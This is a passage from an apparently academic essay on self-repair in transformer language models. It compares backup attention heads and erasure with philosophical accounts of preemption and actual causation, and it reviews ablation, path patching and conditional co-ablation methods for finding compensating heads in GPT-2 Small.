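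The backup heads do seem to take over a task. Rushing and Nanda explain them with the iterative inference hypothesis, the idea that each layer receives a draft of the final prediction and refines it. Suppose a signal in the residual stream indicates that a name should be copied. The first head that can copy the name does so and adds a signal that the copying is done, so later heads that could also have copied it do less. If an ablation removes the first head, the second signal is missing, and a later head copies the name. On this account, having several capable heads is just a consequence of building up the answer gradually.

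One experiment supports this. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to copy names. As they note, this is equivalent to zero-ablating all the attention heads and MLP layers in between, so it also removes the name movers' output from what the backup heads read. Both groups therefore seem to respond to the same input, and something between them normally suppresses the backups. The self-repressing heads are also consistent with this explanation, because they do less when they receive their own output. But Rushing and Nanda also found self-reinforcing heads, which do more when they receive their own output. If that output were a sign that the task is already done, it should not have this effect.

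Other parts of the network don't look iterative. The indirect-object circuit depends on heads passing information to each other in a particular order, and a later head can't easily repeat a step that other heads needed earlier. This agrees with the informal observation that induction heads and heads that copy from the preceding token seem not to be repaired. Iterative inference is therefore plausible for heads near the end of a computation, such as name movers, but much less plausible for the heads that prepare their input.

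Work on damaged inputs provides a partial comparison. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small transformers without MLP layers on clean arithmetic sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8 and then corrupted some of the numbers. The models often still predicted the right continuation, although they had never trained on corrupted sequences. A model can therefore become robust to a kind of damage without training on it, which makes it less surprising that self-repair arises without dropout.

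After further training on moderately corrupted sequences, a model's accuracy fell to half only when 90 per cent of the positions were corrupted, compared with 40 per cent before that training. By analogy, dropout might strengthen self-repair without being needed for it.

The analogy is limited because a corrupted sequence still contains information about the right answer. Anyone who sees 2, 4, 9, 8, 10 can infer that the 9 should be a 6, and a model can do so with its usual components. An ablation damages the network and leaves the text intact. Garg and Beck call the two problems related but distinct. They also removed attention heads while the models were processing corrupted sequences. Averaged over the choice of layer, accuracy stayed close to normal even when they removed all eight heads in a layer. But they didn't test whether other heads contributed more after the removal, so the result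 could reflect ordinary redundancy.

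## Whether self-repair is a case of preemption

Component A in the invented example resembles the first of the two assassins. A supplies most of the logit, and B contributes nothing while A is working but takes over when A is removed. Mueller argues that self-repair in language models is preemption, and that interpretability researchers therefore inherit a problem from Lewis's theory.

### Mueller's diagnosis

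When researchers call a method causal, they nearly always mean that they change a component's activation and count the component as a cause if the output changes. In effect, they are testing for causal dependence in Lewis's sense, usually one component at a time.

Such tests miss redundant causes. In one of Mueller's examples, two neurons both raise the activation of a third, whose response levels off. Suppose the third neuron's activation is a logistic function of its input, and each of the other two adds 4 to that input. With both active, the activation is 0.9997. With only one active it is still 0.982, and with neither it is 0.5. Someone who removed each neuron separately would conclude that neither matters much. This is overdetermination, because there is no more reason to call one neuron the cause than the other.

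Mueller thinks redundancy is common in networks, since developers can delete many of a model's weights, or train a smaller model to imitate it, without losing much performance. He also counts backup heads and the Hydra effect as documented cases of preemption. If he is right, methods that test one component at a time overlook an unknown number of causes, and only testing every combination of components could guarantee finding them all.

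Mueller argues that a search kept manageable by accepting a few missed causes may not miss them at random. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, the search will systematically miss the more redundant kinds.

He doesn't conclude that researchers should give up counterfactual tests. Theories that define causes by regular succession have trouble distinguishing causes from correlations. Another theory defines causation as the transfer of a conserved quantity, such as energy, but it is unclear what quantity a transformer would conserve. Many alternatives also appeal to people partly because counterfactuals are hard to observe, which is much less of a problem in a network.

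The evidence for overdetermination is weaker than the evidence for backups. Compression shows that a network has more parts than it needs, but not that any two of them could each produce the same effect alone. Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He noted that when components have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so each component makes a measurable difference.

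The 21 heads in the vision-language model Qwen-VL 7B come closer, since the model's answer often depended on the group but on no single head. But the heads are more like voters in an election won by a wide margin than like two rocks that hit a bottle together, because each removal still weakened the answer a little and the experiment didn't show that any head would have been enough alone.

### Whether ablation finds the primary component

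In Mueller's description of preemption, two components would each produce the output alone, but when the primary one is active, it triggers something that cancels the backup's effect. He says a simple ablation would reveal the primary component, but the backup would appear only after the primary had been removed.

He is right about the backup, but his claim about the primary component doesn't follow. If the backup fully produces the output once the primary component is gone, ablating the primary component doesn't change the output. Its total effect is therefore zero, and ablation doesn't detect it.

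In practice, ablation often finds primary components because repair is usually incomplete. McGrath and colleagues make this point about automated searches, which would have no effect to detect if repair were complete. But a weakened effect can still mislead. In the invented example, the intact logit was 3.0. Suppose the strongest rival token has a logit of 2.2, which no ablation changes. Without A the logit is 2.4, so the model makes the same prediction. Without C it is 2.0, so the model predicts the rival token instead. The prediction therefore depends on C and not on A, although A contributes twice as much.

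McGrath and colleagues also suggest that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation. If so, the ablation test is least reliable for the components researchers most want to find. Removing a group of strong retrieval heads produced no loss on average in the three smaller Pythia models that Gupta and colleagues tested.

Wang and colleagues found the name movers by path patching, which prevents later attention heads from responding. They needed ablation only to find the backup name movers.

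### A chain from the primary component to the output

Lewis's chains can count A as a cause of the prediction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the dictator's death depends on the bullet in flight because the second assassin has already held his fire by then. Similarly, a transformer's layers run in a fixed order, so once B has read the residual stream and added its output, nothing later can change B's contribution to this prediction.

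Suppose we let A run normally and subtract its vector from the residual stream just after B's layer. B has already contributed 0.0, so the logit falls from 3.0 to 1.0 and the rival wins. The prediction therefore depends on A's vector being in the stream at that point, and the vector being there depends on A. This gives a chain of dependence from A to the prediction, even though the prediction doesn't depend on A. No such chain runs from B's ability to take over to the prediction.

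The fall of 2.0 in the second step is the size of A's direct effect. If several backups lie in different layers, one has to subtract A's vector after the last of them has read the stream. Subtracting it after every component has run, with the normalisation factor held fixed, changes the logit by exactly the direct effect. Projecting a component's output through the unembedding therefore measures the last link of a Lewis chain.

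A's share of the residual stream is a less ordinary object than a bullet, because the stream is a single vector that doesn't show which component added what. But someone who has saved A's output can subtract it from the stream and compare the result with the actual stream, which is all the chain requires.

### Chains in larger circuits

Another reason Mueller is wary of chains is that counterfactual dependence isn't transitive, as the example of the hiker and the boulder shows. If an output depends on B and B depends on A, he mentions two conditions that together guarantee that the output also depends on A. Each value of B must result from some value of A, and every path from A to the output must pass through B. Networks will seldom meet either condition, because many components influence each neuron and the number of paths grows with every layer. The whole residual stream at one layer could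 serve as a bottleneck, but it is too large to interpret as a single unit.

An example from the small model Pythia-70M shows why this matters for explanations. Earlier researchers had traced how the model continues a numbered list with "4". Their circuit included a feature, a pattern of activity extracted from the model's activations, that represents succession. But the circuit contained nothing that fed into that feature, because the search had kept only parts with a large enough effect on the output.

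Mueller repeated the search with the succession feature's own activation as the target. He found a chain from features for particular numbers, through features for sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. He also found a feature that is active inside citations and may have little to do with counting. Counting only parts that affect the output had left the succession feature unexplained, but following every local dependence would add many irrelevant parts. He recommends keeping some of the local dependences.

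Anyone who uses a chain to show that A causes the prediction must either accept, as Lewis did, that the boulder caused the hiker to walk on, or find another test that separates the two cases.

### Holding the backup fixed

Yablo (2002), in *De Facto Dependence*, proposes a test that holds certain facts fixed instead of using chains. In his version of the rock-throwing case, where the target is a window, we remove Suzy's throw but hold fixed that Billy's rock never touches the window. The window then stays whole, so the breaking depends on her throw once the right things are held fixed. Yablo calls this de facto dependence, and says that theories by the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock and by Pearl are probably closest to his own.

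The fact that Billy's rock never touches the window helps to make Suzy's throw a cause of the breaking, though it is not itself a cause. Yablo calls such a fact a "cause maker". B's zero contribution has the same role in the invented example. If we hold B's contribution at zero and remove A, the logit falls to 1.0.

The test needs a rule about what one may hold fixed. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, developed an influential set of rules with Pearl. Their earlier definitions allowed a researcher to set other variables to values they didn't actually have, which produced some strange causes. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee, although nobody has poisoned it. The antidote counted as a cause of the man's survival because it would have saved him if there had been poison. Halpern therefore changed the definition in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*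 (2015), so that one may hold variables fixed only at their actual values.

The modified definition applies to a causal model whose exogenous variables have particular values. Let $\vec X = \vec x$ say that one or more variables have certain values, and let $\varphi$ describe the effect. Then $\vec X = \vec x$ is an actual cause of $\varphi$ if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1:** $\vec X = \vec x$ and $\varphi$ are both true.
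- **AC2:** For some choice of other variables $\vec W$ and some alternative setting $\vec x'$, the intervention $\mathrm{do}(\vec X = \vec x',\ \vec W = \vec w)$ makes $\varphi$ false, where $\vec w$ are the values that $\vec W$ actually has.

- **AC3:** No smaller part of $\vec X$ satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC2 means that changing $\vec X$ while holding $\vec W$ fixed would remove the effect. If $\vec W$ is empty, AC2 is the ordinary test of dependence, so any individual variable on which an effect depends is one of its causes. AC3 excludes irrelevant additions to a cause. Without it, dropping a cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire.

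Suzy's throw counts as a cause because the shattering depends on it if we hold fixed that Billy's rock doesn't hit. Billy's throw doesn't count, because the shattering doesn't depend on it whichever actual values we hold fixed. When both rocks hit the bottle together, neither throw is a cause alone, but the two throws together are, and Halpern calls each of them part of a cause. If a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2, any eight of the 17 votes form a cause, since eight voters would have to switch sides to change the result. In the vision-language model, a group of heads would be a cause in the same sense if removing all of them changes the answer but removing only some of them doesn't.

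The definition also matches common sense about the boulder, at least in the small model given earlier. Without the boulder, the hiker walks on whether or not we hold fixed that he ducked. But the result changes if we add a variable for whether the boulder reaches the place where his head was. If we hold fixed that it does and remove its fall from the mountain, the hiker has no warning, doesn't duck and gets hit. The boulder's fall then counts as a cause of his walking on. So what we can hold fixed depends on which variables the model contains.

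### Backup and erasure under the same test

In the toy model from McGrath and colleagues, $y = x + f(x,u)$ with $x = u$, ablation does not distinguish a backup from an eraser. We can apply Halpern's definition by treating the later component's contribution, $f(x,u)$, as a separate variable $F$ and setting $u = 1$. Under the backup equation, $F$ is 0 when $x = 1$ and 1 when $x = 0$, while under the erasure equation $F = -x$.

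| | Intact | $x$ removed, $F$ responds | $x$ removed, $F$ held at its intact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | $1 + 0 = 1$ | $0 + 1 = 1$ | $0 + 0 = 0$ |
| Erasure | $1 - 1 = 0$ | $0 + 0 = 0$ | $0 - 1 = -1$ |

Removing $x$ leaves $y$ unchanged in both rows, so $y$ doesn't depend on $x$. But removing $x$ while holding $F$ fixed lowers $y$ by 1 in both rows, so by the modified definition, $x = 1$ is an actual cause of $y = 1$ in the backup model and of $y = 0$ in the erasure model.

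The verdict on the backup is the same one we want for an assassin who shoots before his colleague has to. The verdict on erasure is much harder to accept, because the 1 that $x$ adds triggers a component that subtracts it again. Halpern discusses a story with the same structure. A bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee, and an assassin then adds poison, which he would not have done without the antidote. The man survives. If we hold the poison fixed, his survival depends on the antidote. The antidote is therefore a cause under all three versions of the definition, although the bodyguard only neutralised a danger that he had brought about himself.

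Describing the effect more carefully removes some of the oddity. Removing $x$ never raises $y$ above 0, so $x$ is not a cause of $y$ being as low as 0. The eraser is a cause of this, because $y$ would have been 1 without it. But the claim that $x$ kept $y$ from falling below 0 remains, and it still seems wrong, since nothing would have lowered $y$ if $x$ had been absent.

### Three attempts to separate them

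Yablo saw this problem in an example from the philosopher Hartry Field. Billy plants a bomb under Suzy's chair. She notices it, moves away before it explodes, and later passes a medical check-up. If we hold fixed that the chair explodes, her good health depends on Billy planting the bomb, since the sight of it made her move. Yablo calls her need for this warning artificial, because her good health still required everything it would have required without the bomb, and the bomb only added another requirement.

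To apply this to McGrath's equations, we ask what $y$ would have depended on if $x$ had been absent. In the backup model, $y = 1$ would have depended on the backup's contribution. When that model is intact, $x$ supplies what the backup would have supplied, so it meets a need that would have existed without it. In the erasure model, $y = 0$ would not have needed a contribution from anything. The need for $x$ arises only because $x$ triggers the eraser, so that need is artificial.

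Yablo's idea gives the usual judgement in both cases, and an experiment could approximate it by ablating a component and checking whether the output now needs a positive contribution that it didn't need before. The full theory is harder to apply because it compares how natural it is to hold different facts fixed, and Yablo deliberately postpones the question of what "natural" means.

Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, instead adds information about what normally happens. A hypothetical situation that is less normal than the actual one then can't establish that something is a cause. For example, if an assassin normally adds poison only when there is an antidote, we can ignore the situation where he adds poison without one, which is the situation that made the antidote look like a cause.

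This is difficult to transfer to networks. To show that $x$ is a cause in the erasure model, we imagine that the eraser cancels a contribution that is absent. To show it in the backup model, we imagine that the backup stays inactive even though the primary component is missing. In both cases, a later component violates its equation. If that makes a situation abnormal, we lose the verdict we wanted to keep as well as the one we wanted to avoid.

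Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, doubt that a model as simple as the backup equation can represent preemption. They compare preemption with a switch that sends current through one of two circuits, each of which turns on the same light. The light is on in either position of the switch, so most people would say the switch doesn't cause it to be on. With $u = 1$, McGrath's backup model has the same form, because $y$ is 1 through $x$ if $x = 1$ and through $F$ if $x = 0$. Both models reduce to $Y = X \lor \neg X$, so a definition based only on these equations has to treat $x$ and the switch alike.

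Halpern's modified definition counts both as causes once the model includes the separate circuits. Lee and Bareinboim propose a definition under which the switch is not a cause. It requires the effect to depend on the cause when one sets suitable other variables that changing the cause does not affect. If the cause works through intermediate events, each of those must itself be a cause. The alternative value of the cause must not meet the same requirements. Suzy's throw meets the definition in the detailed model, which has a variable for each rock's hit, but $x$ does not meet it in the bare backup model.

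Adding the intermediate step from Lewis's chain doesn't help here. With one variable for $x$'s share of the residual stream after the backup's layer and another for the backup's contribution, the model is exactly that of the two circuits. Lee and Bareinboim say in a footnote that early preemption generally, where the backup shuts off when it detects the primary cause, has the structure of a switch.

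Their other suggestion is to describe the outcome in more detail. Suppose two people each send a file to a server that keeps only the first one it receives. The server will hold a file either way, but which file it holds depends on whose arrives first. Similarly, a name mover and its backups probably don't add identical vectors, so the final state of the residual stream would depend on the name mover even if the logit did not. This has the same problem as the earlier appeal to fragile events, since almost every component affects the exact final vector.

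A name mover still seems more like Suzy than like a switch, because it itself writes a vector that raises the right name's logit, while a switch directs a current that comes from elsewhere. The yes/no equations leave out this difference, but it is clear from the transformer's design. The case for calling self-repair preemption therefore rests partly on how the residual stream works, not just on which outputs depend on which components.

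### Continuous networks and yes/no causes

The direct effect is a graded version of the holding-fixed test. It corresponds to AC2 with every other component in $\vec W$, but it also measures how much the logit changes. A component with a nonzero direct effect is therefore an actual cause of the logit's exact value.

The converse doesn't hold, because a head that only passes information to later components may have no direct effect even though the output depends on it. Halpern's definition counts such a head as a cause because it allows $\vec W$ to be empty. Path patching corresponds to intermediate choices of $\vec W$, where only some components respond.

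The problem with erasure also applies to the direct effect, which is −1 in McGrath's toy model whether the later component is a backup or an eraser. McGrath and colleagues warn that when a later MLP layer will inevitably undo part of a component's output, we can't interpret the effect on the logits from that output alone.

Mueller argues that the philosophers' puzzles, which concern events that either happen or don't, also arise for components, which contribute to an output by degrees. For example, A may strongly affect B, and B may strongly affect the output, while A barely affects the output because it also triggers something that cancels B's effect. He adds that researchers usually turn the degrees into a yes/no classification when they choose a cutoff for which components belong to a circuit.

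The sceptic has a point about partial repair, though. In the invented example, removing A lowers the logit from 3.0 to 2.4, so its exact value does depend on A, and we can call A a cause of that value without appealing to preemption. Preemption matters only when we ask about an event such as the model's choice of token. With the rival token's logit at 2.2, the model makes the same choice without A. If the rival's logit were 2.5, the mechanism inside the network would be the same, but removing A would change the choice, so A would be an ordinary cause on which the prediction depended.

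Using only exact values wouldn't solve the problem either, because almost any ablation moves a logit slightly, so almost every component would count as a cause. The total effect of removing A would also still be less than a third of the direct effect, whatever we call the relation between A and the prediction.

When contributions are partial, what counts as a cause under the modified definition also depends on the alternatives in the model. In an example from *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017), Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. If Julie could have given nothing, Bob's death depends on her dose alone, and Jane's is not part of any cause. If Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, changing her dose alone would not have saved him, because the two halves would have made a lethal dose. The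 two doses together are then a cause, and Jane's is part of it, although she did the same thing in both cases.

In a network, the ablation method determines which alternative values a component can take. Suppose a token needs a logit of at least 2.0 to win, and one component contributes 1.0 and another 2.0. Zero-ablating the larger contributor leaves 1.0, so the prediction depends on that component and the smaller contributor is not part of a cause. If the larger contribution can only be replaced with 1.0, the token still wins. It then loses only if both components change, so the smaller contributor becomes part of a cause. Dyrkolbotn objects that one person's causal status shouldn't vary with another person's options without a specific reason. He prefers to treat causes as contributors, which would count Jane as a cause whether she gave 1 per cent of a dose or 99.

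### If compensation is proportional

The definitions of preemption don't require a backup to respond abruptly, although one that switches on after a failure fits the story of the assassins better than one that responds gradually. The definitions depend on the outcomes with and without the primary component, and a gradual response can produce the same two outcomes as a switch.

How B's response varies with the size of the reduction in A matters more for Lewis's idea of influence, which concerns small alterations. Suppose we reduce A's output by 0.2. If B stays off until A is mostly gone, the logit falls by the full 0.2. If B makes up for 70 per cent of any reduction, the logit falls by 0.06. If B made up for all of it, no alteration of A would influence the logit, just as Jones's initial brain state makes no difference to what he does while the neuroscientist watches him. We would then need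 a chain or the holding-fixed test to recognise A as a cause.

Whether a case of self-repair is preemption also depends on what the compensating component does when it gets no signal from the primary component, A. If it starts adding to the right answer, it is a backup in the relevant sense, because A's activity had prevented it from making that contribution. If it only stops subtracting from the right answer, its earlier effect was erasure, and A had not preempted a second cause of the output.

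The two strong counterweights described earlier seem to have been erasing. Ahmad and colleagues measured each neuron's contribution at doses of 1 and −1. Linear interpolation between those measurements would put the Gemma neuron at about −0.5 and the Qwen neuron at about −1.7 when the core carried no information about the verdict. Both would still have worked against the right answer, though less strongly than in the intact model. They supported the right answer only when the core was pushed towards the wrong verdict.

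Ahmad and colleagues interpret the backup behaviour in GPT-2 Small in the same way, as the release of opposition that was always active. This interpretation fits the two heads that suppress the right name, but it fits the backup name movers less well, since they seem to take over some of the copying. Self-repair on this task is therefore partly preemption and partly a reduction in erasure. Normalisation's contribution is neither, because it enlarges the effects of components that were already active.

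### Which component is responsible

McGrath and colleagues ask whether we should assign responsibility for an output to the attention layer that has the effect in the intact network or to the circuits that compensate after that layer is removed. They suggest that Halpern's work on actual causation may help answer this.

Under the modified definition, the primary component is an actual cause of the output reaching its level, and a true backup, which is silent in the intact network, is not. Activating the backup as well would only have raised the output further. The backup instead explains why the output would have survived the loss of the primary component. An eraser, by contrast, acts in the intact network and is a cause of the output being no higher than it is.

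The definition is harder to apply to a whole network. Ruling out a component as a cause requires checking that the output does not depend on it, whichever other components are held at their actual values. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, so for each head there are $2^{143}$ sets of other heads to check, or about $10^{43}$. Including MLP layers or different replacement values would add more checks.

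Lee and Bareinboim timed several methods on random models with yes/no variables. Programs that checked Halpern's modified definition and two of its competitors took more than ten seconds once a model had more than about 12 variables. The program for their own definition typically took less than a second with 20 variables if each variable had at most three direct causes. It is guaranteed to be efficient only while the number of direct causes and the length of the longest path stay fixed. A transformer is far from meeting that condition, since the input to a head in the last layer of GPT-2 Small is a sum that includes the outputs of all 132 heads in earlier layers.

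Showing that a component is a cause can take much less computation, because one suitable set is enough. Suppose removing the component's direct contribution would change the prediction while everything else stays fixed. Then all the other components together form such a set, and the values from the intact run are enough to check this.

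## Measuring importance when other components can compensate

The intact run is enough to show that a component writing directly to the logits is a cause of the output. Researchers usually also want to know, for example, which other components would take over if it were removed, or which ones they must remove to disable a behaviour. Rushing and Nanda point out that self-repair makes even the idea of a component's true effect unclear. If a head has a large direct effect but later components fully make up for its removal, one could call the head either irrelevant or important but compensated for.

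Several procedures measure something more specific than the effect of removing one component. They are easiest to compare in a small case with a primary component P and a full backup B. On the original prompt, P supplies the answer, an output of 1, and B contributes nothing. Removing P leaves B to supply the answer, so the output is still 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. Removing one component at a time therefore gives P and B each a score of zero.

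### Freezing later components

If we remove P and hold B at its intact value of 0, the output falls from 1 to 0. Removing B while holding P at its intact value changes nothing. So when we freeze the other components, only P counts as important, and P is the component that produced the output in the intact run.

Applying the unembedding to each component's output gives the direct contributions to the logits for the whole network in one run. Tracing contributions through intermediate components requires path patching, which takes far more compute. GPT-2 Small has 9,504 pairs of heads in which the first is in an earlier layer than the second, and each pair needs its own run.

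The result also depends on which components are frozen. Rushing and Nanda froze everything after an ablated head except the final normalisation, then froze the normalisation too. The difference between the two results showed how much of the lost effect the rescaling had restored. They suggest freezing the normalisation or patching single paths to keep an intervention from pushing the model too far from its ordinary states.

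Freezing does not reliably predict the effect of actually removing a component. P gets a score of 1, but the model still gives the answer if a developer deletes P.

The same technique can show whether suspected backups compensate. On the prompts in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ablating the three name movers of GPT-2 Small lowers the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29. Also holding the eight known backups at their outputs from the intact model lowers it by another 0.57, about twice the first drop.

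### Patching in both directions

Mueller argues that removing components misses redundant causes, so one can also activate components, using the denoising described earlier. We run the model on an altered prompt where neither P nor B supplies the answer, then insert the output P had on the original prompt. The answer returns, so P is sufficient for it, although not necessary. This procedure would also find two components that supply the answer at the same time, like the inputs to the OR gate.

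Denoising does not reveal B, however, because the output we save and insert comes from the original prompt, where B was inactive. We would have to save B's output from a run in which P had been ablated, which requires knowing about P first.

Unlike freezing, denoising can distinguish a backup from an eraser in the toy model $y = x + f(x,u)$. On the altered prompt, $u = 0$ and $y = 0$. Setting $x$ to 1 raises $y$ to 1 if the later component is a backup, but leaves $y$ at 0 if it is an eraser, because an eraser responds by subtracting 1.

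This advantage can disappear when components respond in proportion. In the invented example, A contributes 2.0 and C contributes 1.0, and B adds 1.4 once A is gone. Suppose that on an altered prompt only C contributes, so the logit is 1.0. If B can't go below zero, inserting A's original output raises the logit by 2.0. But if B's response is linear and can go below zero, inserting A's output makes B subtract 1.4. The logit then rises by only 0.6, the same amount it fell when we ablated A. In a fully linear network, ablating a component and inserting its output have equal and opposite effects, so doing the insertion as well adds information only where the response is nonlinear.

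Testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small in both directions takes 290 runs, including the two unpatched ones. The results also depend on the pair of prompts, as in the Colosseum example.

### Removing several components together

Removing P and B together lowers the output from 1 to 0, so joint ablation detects redundancy that separate ablations miss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* compares joint and separate ablation of the name movers and their backups by measuring how much each reduces the logit difference.

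| Heads removed | Sum of separate losses | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

For random heads the two figures were about equal. One can express the excess as an interaction. If $\delta$ is the loss from a removal, the interaction between two components is

$$I_{PB} = \delta_{PB} - \delta_P - \delta_B$$

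In the small case, this is $1 - 0 - 0 = 1$. The whole effect is an interaction, because neither component has any effect on its own.

The right set of heads to remove is hard to find. GPT-2 Small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 triples, and larger sets soon become too numerous to test. A greedy search finds the head whose removal does the most damage, removes it, and repeats the process with the remaining heads. Choosing ten heads this way takes 1,395 runs. But in the small case, the first step finds no damage from removing P or B, so the search has no basis for picking either. Greedy search works only if repair is incomplete enough that removing a single head still does measurable damage.

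A successful search also doesn't show which members of the set were active. The answer depends on P and B together, although B was idle. Halpern's modified definition would exclude B by holding it fixed, but joint ablation doesn't hold any component fixed.

### Testing whether a circuit is complete

Removing the same heads from a circuit and the full model, as Wang and colleagues did for the indirect-object task, tests whether the circuit is complete. Let $G$ be the circuit, $N$ the full network and $K$ any set of heads in the circuit, and let $F$ be the average logit difference. For the circuit, one computes $F$ with everything outside it ablated. The gap is then

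$$\left|F(G \setminus K) - F(N \setminus K)\right|$$

and it should be small for every $K$.

In the invented example, a circuit of A and C gives a logit of 3.0, the same as the full network. If we remove A from both, the circuit gives 1.0 and the network gives 2.4. The gap of 1.4 is the contribution of B, which the circuit leaves out. Adding B to the circuit closes the gap.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so in practice researchers can test only some of them, and a pass covers only those. The full network also passes trivially, so researchers need a separate check that the circuit contains nothing superfluous. When a circuit fails, they can tell from the gap that something is missing, but not what it is.

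### Searching for backups after a removal

*Conditional Co-Ablation* offers a way to identify the missing heads, by measuring every remaining head once with the primary components in place and once without them. The researcher has to supply the primary set $S$. Let $z_0$ be the logits of the intact model and $z_S$ the logits after removing $S$. The effects of removing a candidate $u$ in the two states are

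$$\delta_u = z_0 - z_{\{u\}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \delta_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}$$

and the score is the growth in the size of the effect:

$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u)$$

The size $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by each token's probability in the intact model and averaged over prompts. It is zero when all logits shift equally, and changes to the logits of tokens with near-zero probability in the intact model contribute little.

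In the invented example, suppose the vocabulary has only the right token and one rival with a logit of 2.2. The right token's logit of 3.0 gives it a probability of 0.69. With two tokens, the variance is 0.69 × 0.31 times the squared change in the logit. Removing B has no effect while A is present but lowers the logit by 1.4 once A is gone, so B's score is 0.69 × 0.31 × 1.4², or about 0.42. Removing C lowers the logit by 1.0 whether or not A is present, so C's score is zero, even though C matters more than B in the intact network.

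An eraser would get a negative score, because removing it makes a difference only while there is something to erase. Comparing each head's direct contribution before and after the ablation is simpler, but it can't make this distinction, because the contribution rises in both cases. When the researchers tried this method, its top eight heads repeatedly included head 10.7, one of the heads that suppress the correct name.

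They also prove that you can't always identify a backup by measuring single components in the intact model. In their example, a backup and an irrelevant component have the same activation, and slightly changing or removing either one alone doesn't affect the output. The output depends on the backup only after the primary component is removed.

#### Finding the known backups

The researchers removed the three name movers of GPT-2 Small and ranked the other 141 heads. They measured success by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Random ranking would give 0.5 on average.

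| Basis for ranking the heads | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing each head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based estimate in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing each head once the name movers are gone | 0.758 |
| Correlation with the name movers' activity in the intact model | 0.93 |
| Growth in a gradient-based estimate | 0.938 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
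| Change in direct contribution to the answer | 0.971 |

Unless the intact effect is subtracted, heads that were important all along also rank high, and the AUC falls to 0.758.

The score is less impressive at picking out individual backup heads. Its eight highest-ranked heads include four of the eight backups, and its top twenty include about six. The AUC can still be high because most of the 133 other heads are easy to rank below the backups.

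Two other methods work almost as well. One compares a gradient-based estimate in the two states. The other looks for heads whose activity rises and falls with that of the name movers, and it requires no ablation. These results don't contradict the proof, which concerns components measured one at a time and backups that are perfectly silent. Real backups leave more evidence. For example, these eight already add a combined 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model.

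The labels could favour the method, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by ablating the name movers. So the researchers built a second reference set using only the intact model, choosing heads that attend to names and copy them but contribute little. Three of its five heads are known backups. The score's AUC on this set was 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation and 0.955 for correlated activity.

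A further control shows that it matters which heads are removed. From 5,000 random groups of three heads, the researchers chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in how much damage removing them did, and in how much it changed the output. Conditioning on these groups gave an AUC of about 0.40, so disturbing the model by a similar amount is not enough to reveal the backups.

#### What takes over, and how gradually

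The experiments also show that the eight known backup heads supply only about half of the heads' response to removing the name movers. The removal took away 2.52 of direct contribution to the logit difference. The direct contribution of the backups then rose from 0.57 to 1.68, while that of the other 133 heads rose slightly more, from −0.77 to 0.39. Some of the other half probably comes from the suppressing heads.

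On average, the backups respond gradually. The researchers scaled down the name movers' outputs in steps of a quarter and measured how much the model lost, on average, when they also removed one backup. The loss rose from 0.047 with the name movers intact to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The steps are almost equal, as expected if compensation is proportional. This adds to earlier evidence for a proportional response, which came mostly from heads and neurons that oppose the answer, whereas these heads promote it. As with that evidence, though, the figures are averages, so individual responses could still be abrupt.

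#### Completing and disabling circuits

The completeness test can check whether the heads a method finds fill the gap in a circuit, but a small gap is poor evidence that they are the right heads. The indirect-object circuit had a gap of 0.47 without any backups, and Wang and colleagues' full circuit had a gap of 0.30. Adding the eight heads with the highest conditional scores to the circuit without backups reduced the gap to 0.24, while adding eight random heads left it at 0.50. Adding the eight heads with the largest effects after the removal reduced it to 0.18, though just one of them was a known backup.

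Backups also matter when disabling a behaviour. An earlier version of the paper reported that removing the three name movers lowered accuracy on the task only from 100 to 97 per cent. The current version reports that removing the known backups as well lowers accuracy to 71 per cent, while removing the eight highest-scoring heads instead lowers it to 78 per cent.

Removing the eight heads chosen by the best gradient-based estimate reduces accuracy to 18 per cent, so someone who only wants to eliminate the ability might prefer that method. The researchers instead judge a removal by how closely it reproduces the logit differences that result from removing the known backups. On this measure, conditional co-ablation is off by an average of 0.99, random heads by 1.24 and the gradient-based choice by 2.70. The gradient-based choice also changes the model's predictions on unrelated text more than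 three times as much. However, conditional co-ablation has only a modest advantage over random heads, and the model keeps most of its ability when the heads it selects are removed.

Pruning poses a similar problem, because developers who delete heads to shrink a model may delete a primary head along with its backup. Mueller suggests that for editing or pruning it may be enough to consider components that directly affect the output. That advice is risky where there are backups, since removing two heads together may hurt performance even if removing either one alone would not.

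The earlier version of *Conditional Co-Ablation* addressed this by remeasuring the heads' importance after every removal, so that a backup gained importance once its primary head was gone. With half of GPT-2 Small's heads removed this way, the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error on text, was 80.6, compared with 112.6 when the heads were measured only once and 201.4 with a gradient-based ranking. The current version omits the pruning results.

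#### Eight other models

No other model has a documented list of backup heads, so the researchers studied induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, in eight models with 160 million to 8 billion parameters. They removed the four strongest induction heads and ten more heads chosen by each method, and compared the damage with that from removing ten random heads.

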